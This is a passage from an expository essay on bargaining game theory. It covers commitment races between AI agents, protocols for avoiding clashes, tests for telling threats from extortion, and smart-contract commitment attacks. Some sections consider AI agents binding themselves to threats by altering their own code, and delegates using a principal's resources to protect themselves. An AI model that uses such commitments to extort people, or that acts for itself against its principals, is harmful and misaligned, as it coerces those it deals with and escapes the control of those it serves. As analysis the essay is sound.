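| Side payments with a third party holding deposits | X or Y | No | Whoever the players' expectations favour |
| Bargaining among many players with commitments to threats (Hart and Mas-Colell) | Linked to the Shapley value when payoffs are transferable | Yes, in that case | Players who add more to the groups they join |
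| Several rounds of announcements and votes, with a penalty for failure (Xiong) | (8, 2) or (2, 5) | Yes, once the order is fixed | Whoever announces first |
| Renegotiation before contracts become known (Merzoni) | For two firms, any profits at least as high as without renegotiation | No | Depends on the equilibrium |
| Costly commitments with precedents (Pei) | For identical players, close to an equal split in some equilibria | No | Neither in those equilibria |

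## When demands are incompatible

When players can read each other's contracts, whoever signs first has an advantage, because the other can only adapt. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 uses these words to commit to paying $16,000 and no more. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than the house, she sells. If she had first committed in the same way to accepting no less than $19,000, he would have paid it.

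Suppose they bargain by letter. A promise binds its author once it is signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both can sign before hearing from the other, and then there is no sale, although both wanted one and neither made a mistake given what they knew. Schelling adds that the buyer can benefit from being out of reach. If the seller knows that her letter won't arrive in time to deter him from committing, she knows that only her own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

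### Insisting or compromising

The two-plan game has the same problem if the players sign their contracts without seeing each other's. Suppose each player can either insist on her favourite plan or compromise. A player who compromises proposes the Nash lottery, which is worth (6, 3), but accepts the other player's plan if the other insists.

| | Player 2 compromises | Player 2 insists on Y |
|---|---|---|
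| Player 1 compromises | (6, 3) | (2, 5) |
| Player 1 insists on X | (8, 2) | (0, 0) |

It is not an equilibrium for both players to compromise, because either could gain 2 units by insisting. There are two equilibria in which one player insists and the other compromises, but the players disagree about who should compromise.

In the remaining equilibrium, both players randomise. If player 2 insists with probability q, player 1 expects 8(1 − q) from insisting and 6(1 − q) + 2q from compromising. These are equal when q = ½. If player 1 insists with probability p, player 2 expects 5(1 − p) from insisting and 3(1 − p) + 2p from compromising, which are equal when p = ½. Each player therefore insists half the time, so all four results are equally likely and bargaining fails a quarter of the time. The expected payoffs are (4, 2.5), which is worse for each player than if both had compromised.

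Bargaining can fail even if neither player randomises. Each does better by insisting whenever she thinks the other is less than 50 per cent likely to insist. If both put the chance at 40 per cent, player 1 expects 4.8 from insisting and 4.4 from compromising, while player 2 expects 3 from insisting and 2.6 from compromising, so both insist and bargaining is certain to fail.

People fail to agree at roughly these rates. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes experiments by the economist Alvin Roth and his collaborators, in which pairs had until a deadline to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets by exchanging messages and proposals. Between 8 and 33 per cent of pairs ended with nothing, depending on the treatment. Failures were most common when both people knew enough to apply more than one standard of fairness, such as equal tickets or equal expected winnings, or when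 it wasn't public who knew what. Roth explained the pattern with mixed equilibria much like the one above, in which each person might insist on either of two standards. His predicted rates were close to the observed ones, though Crawford notes that a later and more comprehensive experiment complicated this explanation.

### Commitments that may not hold

A player who tries to commit can't always be sure that the commitment will hold. The economist Vincent Crawford was the first to model this formally. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, assumed that backing down has a cost, which players learn only after making their demands. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, gives a simplified version:

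1. Two players each demand a share of a pie. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for and split anything left over.
2. If not, each privately learns her own cost of backing down. With probability q it is more than the whole pie is worth, so she is stuck. Otherwise it is zero.
3. Each player sticks to her demand or accepts what the other has left her. If both stick, they get nothing. If both accept, they split the disputed part equally.

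For any q between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which each player demands a share of (1 + q)/2 and bargaining fails with probability q². If q is 0.4, each demands 70 per cent of the pie and bargaining fails 16 per cent of the time. If q is 0.9, each demands 95 per cent and bargaining fails 81 per cent of the time. Neither player asks for less in the second case because the other's demand leaves only 5 per cent, while holding out for 95 per cent with a one-in-ten chance of success is worth 9.5 per cent on average.

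When q is below ½, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure. Suppose q is 0.2 and both players plan to ask for half. If one of them asks for 65 per cent instead, she loses her half when both are stuck, which happens 4 per cent of the time. But she gets 65 per cent when only she is stuck, which happens 16 per cent of the time, and 57.5 per cent when neither is. Her expected share rises from 50 to about 55 per cent, so it is not an equilibrium for both to ask for half.

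The same threshold appears in the two-plan game. Suppose an attempt to insist holds with probability q and otherwise leaves the player free to compromise. A player whose attempt holds gains 2 units if the other is free to compromise and loses 2 units if the other is stuck. If q is below ½, each player should therefore make the attempt whatever the other does. With q at 0.3, bargaining fails 9 per cent of the time, and the expected payoffs are (5.04, 2.94). Above ½, one player may hold back, but in the mixed equilibrium bargaining again fails a quarter of the time. Unreliable commitments therefore make some conflict unavoidable but keep it rare. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur finds that as both sides' power to commit shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches a weighted version of the Nash rule.

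Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, find that if irrevocable commitments have a small cost, negotiators can fail to agree even when both know how much there is to share and that the other is rational. As in a single period of Pei's model, either the negotiators fail to agree with high probability, or one of them takes everything without conflict. Ellingsen and Miettinen conclude that the only workable alternative to costly conflict is for one side to have authority over the other.

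The published version of 2008 adds the possibility that a commitment attempt fails. If attempts succeed with probability q, less than 1, and the cost is small enough, both players always demand everything and conflict occurs with probability q². Making commitments slightly unreliable thus removes the peaceful equilibria. A player whose opponent may be stuck with a demand for everything loses nothing by being stuck too, and she may win if the opponent turns out to be free. In the two-plan game she would lose something, because conceding still gives her 2, so she may hold back when q is above ½. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, the 2008 result also requires that players can attempt commitments only before the negotiations begin.

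A larger cost of insisting reduces conflict, as in Pei's model. If insisting costs each player 1 unit in the two-plan game, each insists only a quarter of the time, bargaining fails one time in sixteen, and the expected payoffs rise to (5, 2.75). If it costs more than 2 units, neither player insists, and they get (6, 3). Two principals could therefore reduce conflict by agreeing that either one must pay a third party a large fee for using a contract that insists on one plan.

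### What later models changed

According to Dutta, Crawford showed that disagreement can occur in equilibrium when commitments are unlikely to hold, and *A bargaining model in general equilibrium* (Gori and Villanacci, 2011) extended this result to commitments that are likely to hold.

Dutta's own results suggest the opposite. In his model, the cost of backing down can be anything from zero to more than the pie, and after making their demands, both players learn these costs almost exactly. His example is the dispute between the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew at first which side the public would support, but rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare would lose more by retreating, and the government backed down.

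Under these assumptions, a greedy demand strengthens the other side. Suppose player 1 demands 80 per cent of the pie, player 2 demands 60 per cent, and the penalty for backing down is 30 per cent of the pie for either player. Player 1 can still gain by conceding, because player 2 has left her 40 per cent, but player 2 can't, because player 1 has left her only 20 per cent. So player 1 concedes, and she would have done better to ask for 40 per cent from the start. With a smaller penalty, either player could gain by conceding, but Dutta shows that the slight uncertainty about the penalty makes the greedier player concede then too.

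If both players face the same cost, this rules out disagreement as long as neither randomises over demands. If their costs are independent, it rules out disagreement when high costs are likely enough. The conflict in the simpler model therefore depends partly on the assumption that backing down is either free or impossible. That assumption may suit programs better than politicians, since a program can have an instruction that nobody can override.

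In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), the players can make new demands if neither concedes, and they know each other's costs from the start. Dutta models players who know each other well by assuming that they never follow a plan that both would rather renegotiate. Such players agree immediately. As concessions become very costly, the outcome approaches a rule that keeps the two players' gains in a fixed proportion, determined by their patience and relative costs of conceding. If the gains are equal, this is the egalitarian rule. In equilibria with delay, the players start with extreme demands and gradually soften them.

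With more than two players, the voting rule also affects whether bargaining is efficient. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players can declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than some minimum. If the decision has to be unanimous, there is always an inefficient equilibrium, and efficient ones exist only if the group is small enough and the declarations are likely enough to bind. If a majority can decide, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave out a player who asks for too much. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, also trace inefficient delay to the unanimity rule. Two players can't avoid the inefficiency by switching to majority rule, because any agreement between them needs both to accept.

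### The commitment race

In his 2019 essay *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described what happens when agents can choose when to commit. The agents he considered choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care how the available options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible commitment if resisting would be worse, and it makes commitments of its own if it expects others to give in. Two of these agents will each want to commit first.

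For Kokotajlo, one commitment comes "before" another if the agent making the second has already learned about the first, regardless of which was made earlier in time. If player 1 knows that player 2 will read her contract and adapt to it, player 1 insists on X and player 2 gets 2. If player 2 commits without looking, and player 1 knows this, the game is simultaneous again and player 2 expects 2.5 in the mixed equilibrium. If player 1 reads a contract that player 2 has already signed, player 2 gets 5. Once player 1 has signed, player 2 gains by reading the contract, because reading it lets player 2 avoid a mismatch. But player 1 insisted on X only because she knew player 2 would read it.

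An agent that commits early knows less about the world and has had less time to think, so its commitment is more likely to be bad. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Both gain if they continue for a long time, but each has a reason to stop just before the other does. Similarly, agents would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit first.

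One objection is that ruinous threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could make a drastic commitment by altering its own code, and could more easily prove that it had done so. It might also be harder to retaliate against and have less of a reputation to protect. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but had no way to make that commitment binding.

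### Would capable agents avoid the race?

A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would not need to hurry to make commitments. The post is about agents that learn of each other's commitments by simulation. Such an agent can take as long as it likes to choose a commitment, provided it does so before it simulates anyone else. An opponent who knows this can't gain by committing sooner, because the agent won't simulate the opponent until its own commitment is final.

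This removes the time pressure, but the agents still choose without seeing each other's commitments, so they have to decide whether to insist on their demands. The post therefore proposes graded punishments. Each agent claims a share of a pie and destroys anything the other takes beyond the remainder. It then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of its claim. If both claim 51 per cent, they end up with 47 per cent each. If both claim 60 per cent, they end up with only 20 per cent each.

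This would have helped the agents who fought because one believed in the Nash rule and the other in Kalai-Smorodinsky. Suppose player 1 claims 6 in the two-plan game and player 2 claims 3.33, and the punishments count one unit of player 2's payoff as two of player 1's. They end up with (4.67, 2.67), which is much better than (0, 0). Their delegates could produce these payoffs by deliberately mismatching one time in six.

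Within days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument about time. An agent could add an exception to its commitment so that it gives in to anyone who became immovable before learning of the exception. The agent then avoids pointless fights, and the exception doesn't seem to encourage anyone to become immovable, since anyone who does so because of it doesn't benefit. But if many agents add the exception, the agents who commit without thinking win again. The author also doubts that an agent can think carefully about its own commitment without accidentally predicting the other agent's. This leaves the narrower claim that graded punishments can keep a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

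Another reply is that agents should choose in advance a policy that covers everything they might learn. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it always follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything. Such an agent can safely read player 1's contract, because what it reads will not change its policy. For example, player 2's policy could be to compromise if player 1 compromises, and to insist at least 30 per cent of the time if she insists. Player 1 then expects 6 from compromising and at most 5.6 from insisting, so she compromises.

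The example works only if player 1 learns of the policy and responds to it. If she has already adopted a policy of insisting no matter what, the two policies clash at least 30 per cent of the time. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, and he thinks agents would want to do it as soon as possible. So choosing policies in advance moves the race earlier, when the agents know even less. A perfect reasoner could work out the consequences of every policy before choosing one, but a real agent has to choose before it has worked all this out, and its early beliefs may leave out much of what matters.

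How often this goes wrong depends on those early beliefs. An agent that expects mostly pliable opponents has a reason to insist, while one that expects stubborn opponents has a reason to compromise. In the two-plan game, a player compromises if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to insist. If both players put that chance at 60 per cent, both compromise and get (6, 3), even though both were wrong about each other. Optimists add that agents shaped by human history or contact with others will probably have learned to resist exploitation, and that others will expect this of them.

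Some experimental evidence supports this view. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) let pairs of people commit simultaneously before dividing 12 euros. The standard prediction for purely self-interested players was that the person receiving the offer would claim 10. Instead, both sides mostly committed to about half, and almost nothing was wasted in the later rounds. But these people shared an obvious standard and had time to learn, and two agents that meet only once in a game like the two-plan game may have neither. Evidence might not correct their beliefs either, because an agent that fears losing its bargaining position has a reason not to look at the evidence.

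### Waiting periods and neutral clauses

Principals who expect a clash can change how commitments take effect. The table shows the results of four such remedies in the two-plan game, assuming the players can verify each other's contracts in time.

| Remedy | How often the demands clash | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous disclosure alone | 25% | (4, 2.5) |
| Commitments that lapse after a clash, with a 10 per cent loss before each new attempt | 90% in each round | (2.14, 2.07) |
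| A waiting period, with equal chances of being first | Never, if the later player yields | (5, 3.5) |
| A clause that yields to the Nash lottery | Never takes effect | (6, 3) |

With simultaneous disclosure, both players submit sealed contracts and open them together, so neither gains by being quick or can read the other's contract before submitting their own. But they are still playing the insist-or-compromise game, so they also need a way to handle the case where both insist.

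A delay in verification can bring back the advantage of moving second. Suppose the players open the contracts at noon, but it takes a day to prove that a delegate is running the contract its principal disclosed. Player 2 could disclose a compromise, read player 1's contract, and, if player 1 has compromised, install a contract that insists on Y before the check.

Letting commitments lapse makes an accidental clash less serious, but players who know they can try again have less reason to avoid one. Suppose that after a clash both commitments lapse, all payoffs shrink by 10 per cent, and the players face the same choice again. In the mixed equilibrium with the same probabilities in every round, player 1 insists 93 per cent of the time and player 2 insists 96 per cent of the time. Both end up with little more than the 2 units they could have had by giving in immediately. A lapse is therefore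 more useful if it leads to a fixed outcome instead of another round.

Late verification can also make a lapsing commitment useless. If player 1's commitment expires at noon and player 2 can't confirm it until one o'clock, the commitment can't influence her decision, but it can still cause a clash before it expires.

The "boomerang" protocol uses a waiting period to sort out clashes before they become final. It needs a shared registry that records when each player publishes a commitment, and it works as follows:

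1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed time, and its author can withdraw it during that time.
2. Before the time runs out, she submits her final decision in a sealed form, which she opens afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so she has no safe way to prove in advance that she will stand firm.
3. The player who published later can make her decision depend on the earlier player's. The earlier player can do the same only if the later player allows it.

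Suppose player 1 publishes a commitment to X, and player 2 publishes a commitment to Y a moment later, before seeing player 1's. Player 2 can then submit the decision "withdraw Y if player 1 keeps X". Player 1 keeps X, so the players get (8, 2) instead of (0, 0). They can also use the waiting time to look for an outcome better for both, though none exists here.

The protocol still rewards whoever publishes first, so the players will race to do so. Player 2 could also refuse to withdraw, hoping that player 1 gives up. Either player could also commit outside the registry, so the protocol works only if commitments made elsewhere are less credible or harder to make.

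The waiting period must also be longer than the slowest verification. If it lasts one day and checking a contract takes two days, both commitments become final before either player understands that they clash. Suppose both players always publish their favourite plans and are equally likely to be first. If verification comes too late one time in five, their expected payoffs fall from (5, 3.5) to (4, 2.8), and player 1 does no better than in the mixed equilibrium without a waiting period.

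With a neutral clause, the players don't have to work out who was first. Player 1's contract could insist on X unless player 2's contract insists on Y and contains the same clause, in which case both delegates will follow the Nash lottery. If both contracts have the clause, the players get (6, 3). A player who switched to insisting without the clause would get nothing, and one who switched to compromising would get 2, so neither has a reason to change. The clause must not make a player yield to a contract that lacks it, because player 1 could then drop the clause and get 8. Both contracts also have to name the same rule, or a way to choose between rules.

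If a delegate treats every unconfirmed contract as hostile, the clause fails when verification comes too late. Player 2's delegate would then insist on Y even if player 1 had included the clause in good faith. A safer instruction is to follow the lottery whenever the other side claims to have the clause and the delegate can't check in time. If player 1 lied and always chose X, the plans would match only when the lottery picked X, which happens two thirds of the time, so player 1 would expect 5.33 instead of 6. If player 2 lied and always chose Y, she would expect 1.67 instead of 3.

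## Checking whether commitments open the way to extortion

Many of the commitments described so far work by making the other side worse off if it refuses. Anyone who writes or judges such a commitment therefore needs to know when it makes extortion possible.

A threat is a commitment to harm the other side, at a cost to oneself, unless it complies. Extortion is using a threat to obtain a concession that the other side would otherwise have no reason to give.

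### Telling threats from other proposals

Three tests help distinguish a threat from an offer, a warning or hard bargaining. All three concern what the committer will do if the other side refuses.

- Baseline test: will the other side be worse off than it would have been without her?
- Cost test: will she lose by doing it, compared with the best she could do at that point?
- No-response test: would she still do it if the other side could not respond to her commitment?

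| Proposal | Worse off than without her? | Costly for her? | Would she do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer: she will keep a bicycle worth $60 to her unless a buyer pays at least $60 | No | No | Yes |
| Hard bargaining: she will keep the same bicycle unless the buyer raises his bid from $80 to $100 | No | Yes | No |
| Warning: she will sandblast her wall tomorrow, so her neighbour should move his car | Yes | No | Yes |
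| Threat: she will scratch the car unless her neighbour pays her | Yes | Yes | No |

The post *extortion and trade negotiations* states similar conditions in terms of payoffs. The threatener must do best if the target gives in, and the target must do worse by giving in than in the default, which is what would have happened without the threat. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the threatener than dropping it. For the threat to be extortion, carrying it out must also leave the target worse off than in the default. Walking away from a trade doesn't meet this condition, because it only returns the target to the default. Fairness isn't one of the conditions, so many boycotts during the civil rights movement might count as extortion, depending on the default.

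### What to compare with

*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) traces most recent philosophical work on coercion to Robert Nozick's 1969 account, which centres on threats. Nozick compared a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. Harry Frankfurt objected that this baseline is often unstable. As the university handout *Coercion* (2026) explains, a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a less attractive offer. Frankfurt preferred to ask what would happen without the proposer, as in the baseline test above.

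Each baseline has awkward cases. A lifeguard who demands $1,000 before rescuing a swimmer leaves the swimmer no worse off than if there had been no lifeguard, but swimmers normally expect lifeguards to rescue them. Nozick considered a slave owner who beats his slave every day and proposes to skip a beating in exchange for a favour. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen. Nozick used whichever of these two baselines the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer accepts several baselines and chooses between them depending on the question at issue.

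Real disputes are often about the default itself. *extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans assumed there would be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets assumed that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory. In another example, two people will both die unless they trade food and water, and it is unclear whether the default is that they both die or that they trade enough to survive.

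The two-plan game has the same problem. Suppose player 1 commits only to X. If the default is a mismatch, she is offering player 2 an improvement from 0 to 2, but if the default is the coin toss worth (5, 3.5), she is demanding 1.5 units from player 2 under threat of a mismatch, which meets all the conditions for extortion. The post *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* similarly concludes that when two superpowers are in a contest with no clear default, extortion is essentially the same as brinkmanship, in which each side risks disaster to make the other give way.

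Whether a punishment clause is extortionate also depends on the default. If both players could expect the coin toss, a clause that punishes player 2 for abandoning it does not require player 2 to accept anything worse than the default. The same clause would be extortionate if it enforced X. States use the first kind of threat when they punish people who break agreements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says is usually justified because it makes private cooperation possible.

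### When the tests disagree

*extortion and trade negotiations* also describes a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them to the couple. Suppose a magazine would pay her $500, and she asks the couple for $2,000. If they refuse, they will be worse off than if she had not been there, so by the baseline test she seems to be making a threat. But selling to the magazine earns her money, and she would do it even if the couple had no way to pay. By the cost and no-response tests, she is only giving them a warning and a chance to outbid the magazine.

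Now suppose she spent $800 waiting outside a hotel known for affairs. The magazine's $500 would not have covered this, so she would not have gone there unless she expected couples to pay. Selling the pictures still passes the no-response test, but the trip doesn't. The test should therefore cover the steps that made the harmful act possible as well as the act itself. This also helps with the case where player 1 altered the harmful act so that it earned her 0.1. If making the alteration reduced her payoff by more than 0.1, she would have made it only for its effect on player 2.

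But some cases have no such step. In the post's example, photographers who avoid these places might fail to make a living and change jobs, leaving only those who happen to work there, none of whom would have chosen the location to extort anyone. The same could happen with delegates if principals keep whichever ones earn the most.

The baseline test alone would condemn too much. *Notes to Coercion* mentions an account on which Smith coerces Jones by asking for a fee to stop watching television, because Jones disapproves of it. Smith enjoys television and would watch it anyway, so it seems wrong to call this extortion. When the tests disagree, I would put most weight on the no-response test, because banning acts that fail it would not stop people from doing what they had independent reasons to do.

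### The arithmetic of a threat

Suppose a threatener demands 3 units from a target and threatens an act that would cost her 1 and harm him by 4.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target pays | 3 | −3 |
| The target refuses, and she carries out the threat | −1 | −4 |
| The target refuses, and she drops the threat | 0 | 0 |

If she can't commit, she will drop the threat after a refusal, since she would lose 1 and gain nothing by carrying it out. A target who knows this will refuse. If she has visibly committed herself, the target is certain she will carry out the threat, so he pays 3 to avoid losing 4.

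If she is unsure whether a target will pay, and he pays with probability p, her expected gain is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1, so the threat is worth making if p is more than 1/4. If the target is unsure whether she is bound, he pays only if he thinks there is more than a 3/4 chance that she will carry out the threat. If she lowered the demand to 1, a target who puts this chance at just over 1/4 would pay, but she would then need more than half of her targets to pay for the threat to be worth making.

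*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg gave in 1959, describes a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts this or punishes him. A central point is that punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, which makes her threats hard to believe. Ellsberg lists four ways around this. The threatener can bind herself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what would be rational for her, or appear to be irrational. In the example, a forfeit of 2 would be enough, because she would lose 2 by dropping the threat and only 1 by carrying it out.

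Some threats are believable without such a device. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody thought he had stayed up recalculating whether this was the right policy. Going to war over Poland was a different kind of decision, and a threat to do so was harder to believe.

A threatener needs little credibility if the target loses little by complying. *The art of blackmail* (InvestSMART, 2013), a column by Tim Harford, tells of a woman who walked into a bank in 1958 with a glass of colourless liquid and a note saying it was acid. She would have gained nothing by throwing it, but the teller gave her a bagful of the bank's money. When the police arrested her at a later robbery, the glass contained tap water. In the numerical example, a target who could pay with somebody else's money would give in to even a slight chance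 of losing 4. A principal should therefore be careful about letting a delegate use the principal's resources to protect itself.

In the two-plan game, player 2's harmful act again lowers her own payoff by 1 and player 1's by 4. Suppose the players have settled on the lottery worth (6, 3), and she threatens to carry out the act unless player 1 accepts one worth (3, 4.5) instead. If player 1 refuses and she carries out the threat, they get (2, 2), so player 1 does better by giving in. Player 1 then loses 3 units, but player 2 gains only 1.5, because each unit she gains along the frontier takes 2 from player 1. Since she loses 1 if player 1 refuses and she carries out the threat, it is worth making only if the chance of compliance is above 40 per cent.

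### Threats that need conditional commitments

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, point out that a successful threat is one that nobody has to carry out, which is why it can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener. An unconditional commitment to harm somebody gives the target no reason to comply. They illustrate this with the following game:

| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
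|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses top | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Player 1 chooses bottom | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |

Player 2 does better by choosing left, whatever player 1 does, so player 1 chooses top and they get (2, 2). Player 2 can't improve on this by committing to a fixed action. Committing to left changes nothing, and if she commits to right, player 1 chooses bottom and she gets only 1. But suppose she commits to choosing right if player 1 chooses top, and left if player 1 chooses bottom. Player 1 now gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so player 1 chooses bottom and player 2 gets 3.

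Allowing only commitments to fixed actions would prevent this, but it would also rule out the flexible lawyers who helped the divorcing spouses cooperate.

### Contracts that cut away options

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a public record maintained by many computers. Everyone can read the program, and its owner cannot change it once it is running. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model games in which players can use such programs to act for them. They draw a game as a tree, in which each branching point belongs to the player who moves there. A player who deploys a contract cuts away some of her own branches. She must leave at least one move at each of her points and make the same cuts at points she can't tell apart.

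In the example with a demand of 3, the target first pays or refuses, and after a refusal the threatener either harms him or does nothing. She has three possible contracts:

1. She cuts nothing. She would do nothing after a refusal, so the target refuses and both get 0.
2. She cuts away the harm. The target refuses again, and both get 0.
3. She cuts away the option of doing nothing. The target now pays, and she gets 3.

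Choosing a contract becomes a new first move, and she picks the third. With one contract, this is the same as a Stackelberg game, named after the economist who in 1934 modelled a leading firm that commits before its rival. With two contracts, the first player to move can also make her cuts depend on the other player's contract.

The order of the contracts can decide who wins. If the threatener goes first, she removes the option of doing nothing, whatever contract the target deploys, and he can then do no better than pay. If the target goes first, he can remove his own option of paying. She would then lose 1 by making a threat and gain nothing, so she doesn't make one.

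Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach argue that going first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty contract. Their argument assumes that contracts can react to later ones. Harrenstein and colleagues study several kinds of commitment and find that committing early is not always better. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who visibly commits to a fixed move loses.

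Making a commitment depend on the other side's commitments can also undermine deterrence. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give the example of the letters in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter ordering retaliation might deter an enemy who knows about it. But if the enemy has already committed to attacking Britain whenever the letter orders retaliation, writing that letter would cause the war it was meant to prevent.

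With three players, the order also determines whether a bystander can protect the target. In another of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples, player 1 goes left or right. If she goes left, player 3 chooses the outcome, and if she goes right, player 2 chooses it. The numbers below show only how each player ranks the outcomes.

| Outcome | Who can choose it | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
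| A | Player 3, after left | (2, 3, 2) |
| B | Player 3, after left | (1, 1, 3) |
| C | Player 2, after right | (3, 4, 4) |
| D | Player 2, after right | (4, 2, 1) |

Without contracts, player 1 goes right and player 2 chooses C. Now suppose player 1 commits first, to going left unless player 2 commits to D. Player 3 would choose B after left, which is the worst outcome for player 2, so player 2 commits to D. Players 2 and 3 are then both worse off than they would be without contracts.

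If player 3 can commit before players 1 and 2, she can promise to choose A if player 1 makes this threat. Player 2 would then get 3 by refusing and only 2 by giving in, so the threat fails and they return to C. But if player 3 commits last, she can't stop the threat from working, because player 2 knows that player 3 prefers B to A once player 1 is bound to go left.

### Stackelberg resilience

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when every player can deploy a contract, regardless of the order. If a designer has shown that a resilient game works well without contracts, that result still holds when the players have them.

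If all players have the same favourite outcome and already reach it in equilibrium, the game is resilient, since nobody can gain from a threat. The prisoner's dilemma is not resilient, because contracts can raise its payoffs from (1, 1) to (3, 3). A lack of resilience therefore doesn't prove extortion, but it is a reason to check whether contracts leave anyone worse off than before.

Whether the two-plan game is resilient depends on the definition. Whoever deploys the first contract gets her favourite plan, for payoffs of (8, 2) or (2, 5). Both pairs are already equilibrium payoffs without contracts, so contracts add no new ones, but each order of deployment eliminates the other player's favourite equilibrium. The game therefore fails the 2023 definition, which requires that no equilibrium payoffs appear or disappear. It satisfies a later definition by Landis and Schwartzbach, which requires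 only that no new ones appear. The stricter definition is better suited to someone worried about who gets to commit first.

Small differences in design can also affect resilience. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow systems, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one, both sides pay a deposit, and the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the program checks the item against the fingerprint, and whoever was wrong loses their deposit.

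Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 6 and the deposit is 3. The buyer normally gains 4. But the seller can commit to sending a wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing a correct one. If the buyer refuses, the seller sends a wrong item and the buyer gains nothing. If he complies, he gets the item but loses his deposit, for a gain of 1. He therefore complies.

This attack earns the seller nothing extra, because she receives the price of 6 either way. It relies on Landis and Schwartzbach's assumption that players who are otherwise indifferent prefer to hurt each other. The buyer must also be able to deploy a contract. The seller delivers before he decides whether to dispute, so she can react to his decision only if he has already fixed it in a contract. Giving the target the power to commit can therefore make him easier to extort.

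The other system sends disputes to an outside judge who is sometimes wrong. Landis and Schwartzbach find this system fully resilient, since a seller who forced a false dispute might lose the judgment. The threat to withhold the item is also weaker in this system.

They also prove that a game that is resilient when a given number of players can commit stays resilient when fewer can, so it is enough to test the case where everyone has a contract. The reverse is not true, because the insecure escrow system is resilient when only one side can commit.

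Testing a game is quick when it has two players who see each other's moves. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's method works backwards from the end of the game and lists the outcomes that the first player to commit can bring about. She can make the other player accept an outcome if she can also steer the game to one that is worse for him. In the example with a harm of 4, she can therefore demand any amount below 4.

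In larger games, the number of possible contracts makes resilience hard to check. A player with 20 choices between two moves can keep both moves or cut either one at each choice, which gives about 3.5 billion contracts, and a contract that reacts to these has to specify a response to each. Checking resilience is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows an efficient method for all such problems. An attacker faces this difficulty too, but she only has to find one contract that works, while the designer has to rule out all of them.

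Contracts can also harm people who are not their direct targets. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies auctions in which users bid to have their transactions included in the next block added to the blockchain. One user can commit in a way that gets her own transaction included for almost nothing and forces the others into a lottery for the remaining space. If the highest bidders don't value the space much more than the middle ones do, all users gain, while the miners who sell the space lose income. A test that covered only the users would miss the miners' loss.

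### The popsicle game

*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) gives an example in which a single seller uses contracts to take everything from a buyer. The buyer walks along a boardwalk, passing popsicle sellers in order. The sellers represent miners on a blockchain that runs a currency exchange. The miners add successive blocks, and each can charge users to include their trades.

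A popsicle is worth 1 to the buyer and costs the sellers nothing to make. Each step along the boardwalk multiplies the buyer's gain by d, so buying from the third seller at price p gives her (1 − p)d². Sellers lose a share α of the price to fees, but the buyer can avoid the fees with a side payment.

If d is 1, the buyer doesn't mind walking, and competition lowers the price to 0. If d is 0.9, seller 2 charges 0 and seller 1 charges 0.1. The buyer gets 0.9 from either, and in equilibrium she buys from seller 1. With fees of 20 per cent, seller 1 earns (1 − α)(1 − d) = 0.08. Competition therefore leaves the buyer most of the value when d is close to 1.

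Now let everyone deploy contracts, with seller 1 first, then the other sellers in order, and finally the buyer. Seller 1's contract is as follows:

1. If any other seller commits to a price below 1, charge 0.
2. Otherwise, if the buyer commits to buying from seller 1 and making a side payment of 1, charge 0.
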